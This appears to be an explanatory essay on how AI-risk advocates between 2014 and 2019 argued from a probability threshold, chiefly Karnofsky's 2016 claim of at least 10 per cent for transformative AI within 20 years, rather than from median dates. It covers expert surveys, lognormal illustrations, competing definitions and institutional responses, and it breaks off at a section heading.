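# Probability thresholds in place of median dates: how the case for early work on AGI was argued, 2014 to 2019

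## What a best-guess date says and what it leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. People have made such forecasts since about the time the field began in the 1950s, and the debate has mostly been over a single date.

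Between 2014 and 2019, some of the people who worked on the risks of advanced AI asked how likely such a system was to arrive within 10 or 20 years, and whether that chance was large enough to justify work in advance. The best-known answer came from Holden Karnofsky, head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The origins of the dates given at the time, and the information those dates left out, help explain why someone would use a probability instead of a date.

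### Which event

AGI is a loose term, and by the early 2010s it was also partisan, because a small group of researchers identified with it. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to poll AI experts without putting many of them off, so they coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI that can do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". This definition was also imprecise. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in, and one expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was.

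Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy in a study last updated in July 2016, suggested a tighter definition. His HLMI must match the median-skilled worker in 95 per cent of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, with up to six months of training for each and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine could therefore meet the definition and still be far too expensive to replace anybody. But a machine that has only just matched workers in the last few occupations will probably be far better than humans at many of the others, so much of what people hope or fear from AI could happen before the HLMI date. Few forecasters define their event in this much detail, so two people who name different years may be forecasting different events.

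### Dates and distributions

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive can express that uncertainty as a probability distribution over arrival years, with some probability left for "never" if needed. The usual headline dates are points on this distribution. The median is the year by which half the probability has accumulated, the mode is the single most likely year, and the 10 per cent point is the year by which a tenth has accumulated. The early-arrival probability is the total probability that falls within a chosen period, such as the next 20 years.

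These numbers differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive. An early example is a blog post of December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, by Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind. For a decade he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he wrote down a whole distribution, his mode was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028. The mean was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. His 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that this range was far too narrow, though he did not dispute the 2025 date. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge would give quite different answers, Legg needed a good explanation of why they did before he could put 90 per cent on an 18-year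 window.

More recently, confusion between the mode and the median has caused trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took the year in the title as a firm prediction. A note had to be added explaining that 2027 was the forecasters' mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with figures based on newer medians and reported that the forecasters had changed their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tries to correct that mistake. Kokotajlo's median did move over those months, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

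### The TOP100 poll

Several polls on human-level AI existed by early 2016, before the larger surveys of 2016 and 2017, but nearly all had an obvious fault. Some had gone mostly to people who were not AI scientists, some to enthusiasts for human-level AI, and some to whoever attended a particular conference. Muehlhauser found one exception, the "TOP100" part of the poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, and Karnofsky agreed that it was the most useful survey available.

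In May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to the hundred most cited living authors in AI, as listed by Microsoft's academic search engine. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or answer "never". Twenty-nine of the hundred replied.

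| Probability that HLMI exists | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50 per cent | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90 per cent | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

This table involves two kinds of median. Each respondent's 50 per cent year is that person's median date. The "median answer" is the middle one when all the respondents' answers are put in order. So 2050 is the middle expert's median date, and people tended to quote that number.

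The means are later than the medians, just as Legg's mean was later than his mode, because outliers can only be late. With 29 respondents, a single answer of 5000 would make the mean about a century later. The standard deviations show how little the experts agreed, especially about the 90 per cent date.

The disagreement is even larger if the "never" answers are included, because Müller and Bostrom left them out of these averages. Of the 170 people who replied across the four groups they polled, 28 answered "never" for the 90 per cent date, 7 for the 50 per cent date and only 2 for the 10 per cent date. If those 28 are counted as later than any date given, the median for 90 per cent moves to roughly the 60th percentile of the dates people gave. The median for 10 per cent hardly changes. The four groups also agreed most closely on the 10 per cent date, with medians between 2020 and 2024, although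 one group consisted of AGI enthusiasts and another leaned towards philosophers and sceptics.

Seventy-one of the hundred did not reply at first. If people who think HLMI is far off or a confused idea tend to ignore such emails, the survey's dates will be too early. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI whom Müller and Bostrom had approached as part of another group, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether the missing replies had skewed the dates, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the silent TOP100 members to respond. Two did, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group did. This is mildly reassuring, but two replies are weak evidence.

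Karnofsky's main reservation was that respondents answered essentially off the cuff, with little attempt to break the question into parts. Müller and Bostrom would probably have agreed, since they said their aim was to "gauge the perception" and warned against treating the results as well-founded predictions.

Karnofsky relied on the 10 per cent date in the table's top row rather than on 2050. That date fell within 20 years of 2016 on both the median (2024) and the mean (2034), and he wrote that a much later one would have led him to think about the issue quite differently. The table does not directly give the chance of HLMI by 2036, but a straight line between the 10 and 50 per cent points puts it at about 28 per cent using the medians and about 12 per cent using the means. These figures are rough because each row pools answers to a separate question, so the resulting curve may not match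 any one respondent's view.

Later polls have asked about other events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's median date is 2050. By contrast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

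### Muehlhauser's "very little"

Muehlhauser concluded that people in 2016 knew "very little" about HLMI timelines. He thought the surveys gave some evidence, since the experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away and had not. But he also had a plausible explanation of how people might produce dates like 2050 while knowing next to nothing. To someone with no idea when a technology will come, ten years feels like the soonest respectable answer when there is no clear path to it, and anything beyond fifty feels overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. They therefore guess somewhere in between, whatever year they are asked. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thought the median had moved later by about a year with each calendar year. Müller and Bostrom knew of a similar tendency for predictions to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people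 make them.

The main alternative to asking experts was to work out when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Muehlhauser put very little weight on this method because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Hardware trends pointed to dates similar to the experts', but this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the experts had probably heard of those trends and may have based their answers on them.

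He also reported that he occasionally changed another forecaster's mind on a point that seemed to matter, such as what to learn from past failed predictions, but the forecaster's overall estimate barely moved. Perhaps the estimate had never been based on the person's reasons. He allowed that the same might be true of his own.

He himself was 70 per cent confident that HLMI was something like 10 to 120 years away, and he called even that forecast unstable and uncertain.

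### The same median with different odds

How much can the width matter? Start the clock in 2016 and let T be the number of years until AGI arrives. Suppose that T has a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of T follows the ordinary bell curve. This is a convenient shape for a waiting time, because T cannot be negative and the late side trails off slowly. Two numbers fix the curve: the median, m, and the spread, σ (sigma). About two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of e^σ of the median, in either direction. The chance of arrival within t years is

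P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The TOP100 median of 2050 is 34 years after 2016. For a 20-year period, ln(20/34) is −0.53. With a spread of 0.25, z is −2.12, and about 2 per cent of the bell curve lies below that. This share is the chance of arrival within 20 years. With a spread of 1.5, z is −0.35 and the chance is about 36 per cent. If the median is 80 years and the spread is still 1.5, ln(20/80) is −1.39, z is −0.92, and the chance is about 18 per cent.

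| Median | Spread (σ) | Middle two thirds of the probability | 10 per cent point | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 years (2050) | 0.25 | 26 to 44 years | 25 years | 2% |
| 34 years (2050) | 1.5 | 8 to 152 years | 5 years | 36% |
| 80 years (2096) | 1.5 | 18 to 359 years | 12 years | 18% |

The first two forecasters both give 2050 as their median date. The third gives 2096 and sounds like the sceptic of the group, but assigns arrival by 2036 roughly ten times the probability that the first does. For the chance of arrival within 20 years to be at least 10 per cent, a forecaster with a spread of 1.5 can have a median as late as 2153, 137 years away. With a spread of 0.25, the median has to be within 28 years.

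A spread of 1.5 is fairly wide. With a median of 34 years, it implies a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2021, whereas the median TOP100 answer put that chance at 2024. The lognormal curve also gives no probability to AGI never arriving, so a forecaster who thinks that has a 20 per cent chance should cut every probability in the table by a fifth. A wider spread raises the chance of AGI within 20 years here because 20 years is less than the median. For a forecaster whose median was 10 years, it would lower that chance.

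An interval is better than a date, but it can still leave a lot open. If Muehlhauser's range of 10 to 120 years leaves 15 per cent on each side, a lognormal curve through it has a median of about 35 years and gives a 32 per cent chance of HLMI within 20. But elsewhere in the same review he confidently predicts that there will be no HLMI within 10 years, so 15 per cent seems high for that period. If the split is instead 5 per cent before year 10 and 25 per cent after year 120, the range still holds 70 per cent of the probability, but the median moves to about 58 years and the 20-year chance falls to 16 per cent.

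A best-guess date of 2050 was not much help to someone deciding in 2016 whether to pay for research on AI risk. It is consistent with a 2 per cent chance of arrival within 20 years, which many people would be content to leave for later, but also with a 36 per cent chance, which few would. Toby Ord makes the same complaint about present-day forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), using Kokotajlo's distribution as it then stood. That distribution had a median of 2030 and gave 28 per cent to the current US presidential term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after and 24 per cent to everything later. On those numbers, a government that planned only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three, and would have given up the chance to hedge against arrival in the current term. Whether to prepare now depends on what preparation costs and how much probability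 falls in the early years, neither of which can be worked out from a median date.

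## The 2016 claim of at least 10 per cent within 20 years

On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he saw a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within the next 20 years, which he defined as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He published the claim as background to Open Philanthropy's plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. A median date alone would not give the probability of transformative AI within those 20 years. To assess the claim, a reader has to know what he meant by transformative AI, why he chose 20 years, what "at least" commits him to and how sure he was.

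### Two definitions of transformative AI

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. Karnofsky therefore asked which developments in history had been the most significant, and whether AI could match them. He settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His first, admittedly rough definition was AI that brings about a transition at least as large as those.

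Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it passes at least one of three tests, which concern science, work and AI-centred technology:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists would have to do, with no human help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
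- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that itself consists of AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The science and work tests concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Human scientists might keep working alongside such systems, and the two together might be faster than the systems alone. Karnofsky specified unaided work to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

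Neither definition implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. He used the detailed definition for his predictions, so the 10 per cent applies to it. That definition is less precise than it looks, because its tests for science and AI-centred technology both rely on the vague phrase about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Only the work test avoids the phrase, and even its result could depend on whether jobs or wages are counted, because wages are concentrated in richer countries. A system that could do most well-paid office work might pass the test on wages while still being unable to do most of the world's jobs.

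### How big the change has to be

Most people who came across the rough definition thought it meant a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this partly to common talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The charts show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

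The underlying figures come from Muehlhauser's longer personal study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He estimated that average life expectancy around the world may have varied by about five years in all the centuries before industrialisation, and that by 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. He noted that the industrial revolution may not have caused all of this change, but the change is a usable yardstick for size whatever its cause.

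If AI transformed a single science and this led to a cure for every cancer, Muehlhauser expected US life expectancy to rise by 2.83 years, with a smaller average gain elsewhere. That is less than a tenth of the rise since industrialisation, so the cure would fall far short of making the AI transformative, even though it would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine. AI that is good at only one science might well qualify, however, if its field led to extremely cheap energy or radically better manufacturing, both of which are on Karnofsky's list of potentially transformative developments.

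A harder, plausible case is AI that makes human researchers vastly more productive but still needs them for some step. It would fail the science test as worded, because it could not do the work unaided, but it would meet the rough definition if the discoveries changed the world enough.

Karnofsky also considered AI that could interpret huge amounts of surveillance data with little human labour, and said that whether it counted as transformative would depend on how things played out. Better police work would presumably not be enough, but permanent authoritarian rule over the whole world might be. Muehlhauser thought such rule could reduce well-being enough to count as a negative transformation, even if it did not kill a billion people within a few decades.

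Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions of "transformative AI" ambiguous, including Karnofsky's, and proposed three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain "transformative" AI does this across most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition fits their highest level, but they use his term for the level below. Someone who uses their definitions and agrees that transformative AI is likely within 20 years therefore has in mind a much smaller change than Karnofsky did.

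Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also noted that no single technology is clearly known to have caused a change of this size by itself. Historians disagree even about how much the steam engine mattered. This is a problem for any test that depends on people crediting one technology as the main driver, since the steam engine might fail it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly answered this by arguing that AI is less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

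Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed a numerical definition in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview. She defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that had doubled every 25 years would then double about every two and a half. This is much easier to check, but it omits some of what Karnofsky wanted to include. A regime that used AI to rule the world indefinitely, for example, might never raise growth. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations found definitions much like Karnofsky's unclear and chose the broader phrase "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had already criticised for leaving "radical" undefined.

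A term meant for planning can be somewhat vague. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly pack a rope for the low visibility, even though none of them will be able to say exactly where they entered the cloud. The concept is most useful while AGI is still far off. In 2016 the vagueness of "transformative AI" was only a minor problem for deciding whether to prepare, though it would be a serious problem for settling a bet in 2036.

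### Why a broader event is at least as likely

Karnofsky intended the term to be generally less restrictive than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain). A system of any of these kinds would probably pass the work test, but other systems could pass it too, because AI could transform the world by outperforming humans in a few domains while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

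If every way for one event to happen is also a way for a second to happen, the second must be at least as probable as the first. This would settle the comparison between transformative AI and HLMI if there were no exceptions. There is one, in a footnote to the post on the Open Philanthropy site: a system might match human workers but cost too much to compete with them. So the exact relation is

P(transformative AI) ≥ P(HLMI) − P(HLMI that is not transformative)

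where all the probabilities are for the same 20 years. If HLMI has a 10 per cent chance and a fifth of that consists of systems that are too expensive, HLMI contributes 8 per cent, and the other routes have to supply the remaining 2.

Karnofsky considered the exception minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. He was probably right about systems that start out only ten times too expensive, but Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI allowed a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker. If the cost halved every two years, such a machine would take about 27 years to reach the worker's wage, which is longer than the 20-year horizon. If the cost halved every year, it would take about 13.

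The larger effect of the broad definition is that no single route has to reach 10 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three tests had a 4 per cent chance of being passed by 2036. The chance of passing at least one would be 12 per cent if no two could be passed together, about 11.5 per cent if they were independent, and 4 per cent if they were always passed together. The tests probably overlapped a good deal, since Karnofsky expected AI that could do most jobs to be far better than humans in some domains, and so to pass another test as well. He gave no such breakdown, but said the large number of possible paths was important to his view.

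A stricter definition of the event can lead to a very different estimate. In a 2023 essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at less than 1 per cent, although they expected "stunning advancements in AI" over the same 20 years. They argued that many uncertain things would all have to happen, and this method, as well as the stricter definition, explains some of the gap between their estimate and Karnofsky's. A person could consistently accept both estimates by thinking that the most likely early routes to transformation do not require AGI.

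Transformative AI is a broad category, and the 10 per cent figure does not distinguish between the kinds of AI within it. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post also published on 6 May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of AI, and not for everything he would call transformative. The figure is therefore not the probability of AI that could cause such an accident. It also does not show which changes would come first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a sudden explosion in AI capabilities, in a world much like today's, with a gradual speeding-up of the whole economy before AGI arrives. The 10 per cent figure covers both, although people would want to prepare for them quite differently.

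### Why 20 years, and what has to happen by 2036

Open Philanthropy had previously used a much longer horizon. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its brief investigation with the same title as the companion post, said only that AI able to do many or all human cognitive tasks might plausibly appear "some time this century".

Karnofsky argued that 20 years should count, in a sense, as "urgent" for a philanthropist. Philanthropy is well suited to slow investments with a low chance of success, and he believed that in many past cases it had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it mainly helped organisations and research fields grow. If a field needs that long to mature, a funder who starts only when the technology is five years away will be too late.

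The shorter horizon also weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that transformative AI would be built with methods so different from those of 2016 that technical safety work done then would be irrelevant. This is less of a worry if the technology is within 20 years than if it is a century away.

None of this is a reason to choose 20 years rather than 15 or 25. If the annual chance is constant and 20 years gives exactly 10 per cent, then 15 years gives 7.6 per cent and 25 years gives 12.3 per cent. The same belief can therefore fall below or above 10 per cent, depending on which round number of years someone picks.

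Muehlhauser later restated the claim with a fixed end date, giving at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2036. On the constant-rate assumption, someone who started at exactly 10 per cent in 2016 should have come down to 7.6 per cent by 2021 if transformative AI had not yet been developed. Anyone still giving 10 per cent in 2021 had therefore raised their estimate for the remaining years.

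He also clarified that Open Philanthropy thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI over the next few decades would more or less lock in the full impact, but did not necessarily expect all of it to be visible by 2036. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been all but guaranteed even though most were still to come. The economic figures in Muehlhauser's longer study show how little an observer might have seen. Before 1800, world output per person had never been much above $200 a year in 1990 dollars. It was only $300 by 1850 and $679 by 1900, then rose to more than $6,500 by 2000.

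This reading is reasonable, since AI that made an enormous transition inevitable in 2035 would matter even if the effects did not yet appear in the statistics. But it makes the claim hard to score. The work test could be applied in 2036, because it concerns what AI can do then and at what price. The science test might take decades longer, because people would first have to see the technology's effects and agree on what had caused them. A forecaster whose prediction seemed to have failed could always say that the decisive change had happened but nobody had noticed it yet.

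Evidence that a change brought by AI was locked in, or very hard to reverse, would not be enough to settle in 2036 whether transformative AI had arrived. The QWERTY keyboard, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, has been locked in for well over a century. The change brought by AI would also have to be heading for something on the scale of the industrial revolution, and its scale would take longer to see.

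### A floor, not a best-guess date

"At least 10 per cent" is a lower bound. It puts the 10 per cent point of the probability distribution no later than 2036 and leaves the rest almost entirely open. Karnofsky also thought it "quite plausibly more than 100 years" before transformative AI would arrive, which is consistent with the claim. For example, the forecaster described earlier, with a wide spread and a median of 2153, gives 10 per cent to the first 20 years and about 58 per cent to a wait of more than a century.

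The claim also sets no upper limit, so someone who thought transformative AI was 60 per cent likely by 2036 could have agreed with it. A lower bound is easier to defend than an estimate, and it may be all that a decision needs. But readers never learn the estimate itself, and many will assume that it is 10 per cent.

In 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gave probabilities for more dates: more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. By then he was using a looser definition, AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". A lognormal curve that passes through the 2060 and 2100 figures gives a little over a quarter by 2036. It also gives about 10 per cent to the first five years, which seems too high, so his real figure for 2036 may have been lower than a quarter. But the calculation shows that "more than 10 per cent" can be consistent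 with a much higher probability.

### The stated firmness and the decision

The two percentages in the 2016 claim are both lower bounds on the probability of the same event over the same 20 years, not the ends of a range. Karnofsky was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce a figure of at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1 per cent. "Robustness" here means how well the estimate would survive further investigation, which is separate from how high the estimate is.

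He was much less confident about forecasting in general. In the same post he wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI in the coming decades, and that trying might be futile. He concluded that it was appropriate to "act as though" the chance was at least 10 per cent and the figure was somewhat stable. This is more modest than saying that the chance is 10 per cent, because it proposes a number to use when a decision has to be made and better numbers would take a long time to get. He based the proposal on expert surveys and, above all, on long private discussions with a few AI researchers.

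Open Philanthropy was deciding how much attention, particularly senior staff time, to give AI risk in 2016. Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have considered the cause important enough to be a focus area, but not such a high priority. The forecast therefore only had to justify giving AI risk a higher priority that year, and for that purpose it mattered little whether the true figure was 12 per cent or 30.

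## Who asked the new question and who kept to dates, 2014 to 2019

Karnofsky's figure was new even at his own organisation. Open Philanthropy's report on the same risks, published nine months earlier in August 2015, gave no probability of its own. Over the next three years, a few people adopted his figure or a similar one. Most others who discussed when advanced AI might arrive kept to dates, and some argued that the odds made no difference to what anyone should do.

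### Open Philanthropy before the 10 per cent

People had argued for early work on AI risk without any such figure. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of that work said they both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. Their case for starting early was that a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change, and they did not base it on HLMI being likely within 20 years. This argument from lead time still depends on some view of the odds, since the work could safely start later if HLMI had almost no chance of arriving within those decades.

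Karnofsky asked a related question in June 2014. Few people were working on AI risk, and he wanted to know whether there was "justified confidence that action is not needed now". He guessed that there was not, and that acting had "a reasonable possibility" of helping. This resembles his later claim, but it gave no number or time horizon, and it concerned whether action would help rather than whether AI would arrive.

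The August 2015 report from Karnofsky's organisation said little more about timing. It described the date of HLMI as highly uncertain and mentioned that many researchers in recent surveys gave a "substantial probability" to HLMI in 10 to 40 years. To make the case for preparing, it argued instead that the risks were plausible and the stakes extremely large, and that the extreme uncertainty, taken together with these, "favors preparing for potential risks". Someone who put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at one in a thousand could have agreed with all of that. But it would not have given them a reason to put AI risk ahead of other causes that year, and the 2016 figure was used to provide one.

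In its reading list *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Open Philanthropy now treats Karnofsky's 2016 post as superseding the 2015 report. It also warns there that it has no "institutional view" on AI, because its staff often disagree.

Karnofsky's account of what won him over, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016), is mostly about how AI researchers viewed the risk, rather than about timing. Until 2012 he assumed that computer scientists ignored AI risk because they had strong counterarguments. He then moved to San Francisco, met more people who worked in the field, and found that their colleagues were largely uninterested but had no concrete reasons. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. The book's reception, and a conference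 that followed, convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

By early 2015 he thought the risk was real. In his account's only sentence on timing, he says that over the course of 2015 he significantly changed his mind about "how soon we should expect transformative AI". He gives neither the old estimate nor the new one. He had already accepted the cause, so the change in timing raised its priority.

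A 10 per cent chance of transformative AI also let him argue that at least the event itself was not a remote possibility. Before 2012, most supporters he met of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that works on AI risk, had told him that no other charity could match it, however unlikely it was to succeed, because so much was at stake. He rejected that argument, and MIRI itself opposed arguments of this kind.

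### Who else gave a probability

The clearest repetition of the claim is in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2017 talk by Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy programme officer in charge of the subject. Dewey gave transformative AI a "greater than 10% chance by 2036". He deliberately named a year because Open Philanthropy had said 20 years in 2016, and he did not want it to keep saying 20 years indefinitely.

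Dewey also used the possibility of early AGI to choose between projects, whereas Karnofsky had used the probability to decide how much attention the whole cause should get. One of Dewey's major tests for a grant was whether the work would be useful "if AGI were developed within the next 20 years or so". He thought that support for PhD students passed the test, because they already had many of the skills and could start on the problems soon. But the 10 per cent was for transformative AI, and the test was about AGI, for which he gave no separate probability.

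Other organisations made similar but not equivalent claims. In its 2017 profile of the problem, the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence at 1 to 10 per cent over the next 100 years. This figure combines the chance that such AI arrives with the chance that it then does great harm, and it does not show how much of the risk falls in the first 20 years.

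OpenAI's public position moved closer to Karnofsky's. When the White House asked for comments on AI in the summer of 2016, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that aligning AI systems with their users' values would be important "over the very long term", and that public funding could help researchers start early. By 2018 Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, was arguing publicly that nobody could rule out AGI in the near term. That claim includes no probability, and is consistent with a chance of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

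OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, contained a probability threshold with a horizon and an action attached. The company promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But this is equivalent to a median date less than two years away, so someone who thought only in median dates could apply it. The threshold is also far too high, and its horizon too short, to help anyone decide whether to begin research decades ahead.

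In a 2014 newspaper article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made a well-known comparison between AGI and a superior alien civilisation that sends a message saying it will arrive in a few decades. They argued that nobody would put off preparing until the aliens arrived. The comparison is an argument against the view that a few decades is too far off to plan for. It doesn't address doubts about whether AGI is coming, because the aliens have said that they are. To match Karnofsky's claim, the message would need to name a date within 20 years and have about a 10 per cent chance of being genuine.

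Some altruists argued mainly from the stakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) stresses that smarter-than-human AI, once created, would plausibly be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, which makes its goals attractive to influence. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from the same small community, also reasoned about early arrival, Cotton-Barratt in a 2015 report on dividing effort between early and late scenarios and Yudkowsky in a 2017 essay on why no clear warning of AGI would come.

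### The White House and Stanford reports

In October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to keep to dates. The Council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was "at least decades" away. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only 14 years off, the consensus cannot have included every expert whose view the footnote covers.

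In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, answered the kind of question Karnofsky asked, over the same 20-year horizon. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level in that time. US intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. Holdren and Smith gave no sign of using it, and may have meant 1 per cent. But their words alone do not contradict "at least 10 per cent", especially as they were describing something close to AGI and Karnofsky's event was broader.

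The Council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. On a lognormal curve with a median of 24 years, the chance of arrival within 20 years is about 23 per cent even with the narrow spread of 0.25 used earlier, and about 45 per cent with the wide spread of 1.5. The Council called such predictions highly uncertain and could reasonably discount them, but anyone who accepted the survey's median forecast could not have called arrival within 20 years very unlikely.

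The Council's main argument did not depend on timing. It held that the policies the government should adopt in the near-to-medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the long-term fears were justified. The best preparation, it said, was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed. This is a more serious objection to Karnofsky's approach than any predicted date, because if the Council is right, the same policies are best whatever the probability and there is no threshold to find.

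The weak point in this argument is that the Council also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and how much to invest surely depends on the odds. The odds also matter to a funder choosing between AI risk and its other causes, because they affect where it puts its senior staff. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the Council's report "very promising", mainly because it recommended investing in this research.

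Most of the other reactions MIRI collected from that year concerned research topics, safety methods or public perception, but a few addressed when advanced AI might arrive. President Obama told *Wired* that people would be able to see general intelligence coming "over the course of three decades, five decades", if it came at all, and that future generations would then work out what to do. The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery told the White House that superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, objected to alarming language "in the absence of any quantifiable risk". Karnofsky had offered a number five months before the White House published its report, though it is unlikely to have satisfied Hagemann.

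Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project to assess the field every few years for a century, had published its first report a month earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel examined only eight areas of activity in which AI was already starting to affect urban life, as Grosz and Stone (2018) later explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*. Its finding about the threat is also easy to accept, because a one-in-ten chance spread over 20 years is not imminent by any ordinary use of the word. Russell agreed with the panel's sentence in an email to a reporter whose story Gotcha! reposted, but he questioned whether the panel's outlook was too rosy.

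Individual researchers gave dates too, some of them very late. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in machine learning, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but also that he didn't know. Karnofsky thought Ng could well be right about some forms of advanced AI, but had found no systematic argument for the view.

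### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

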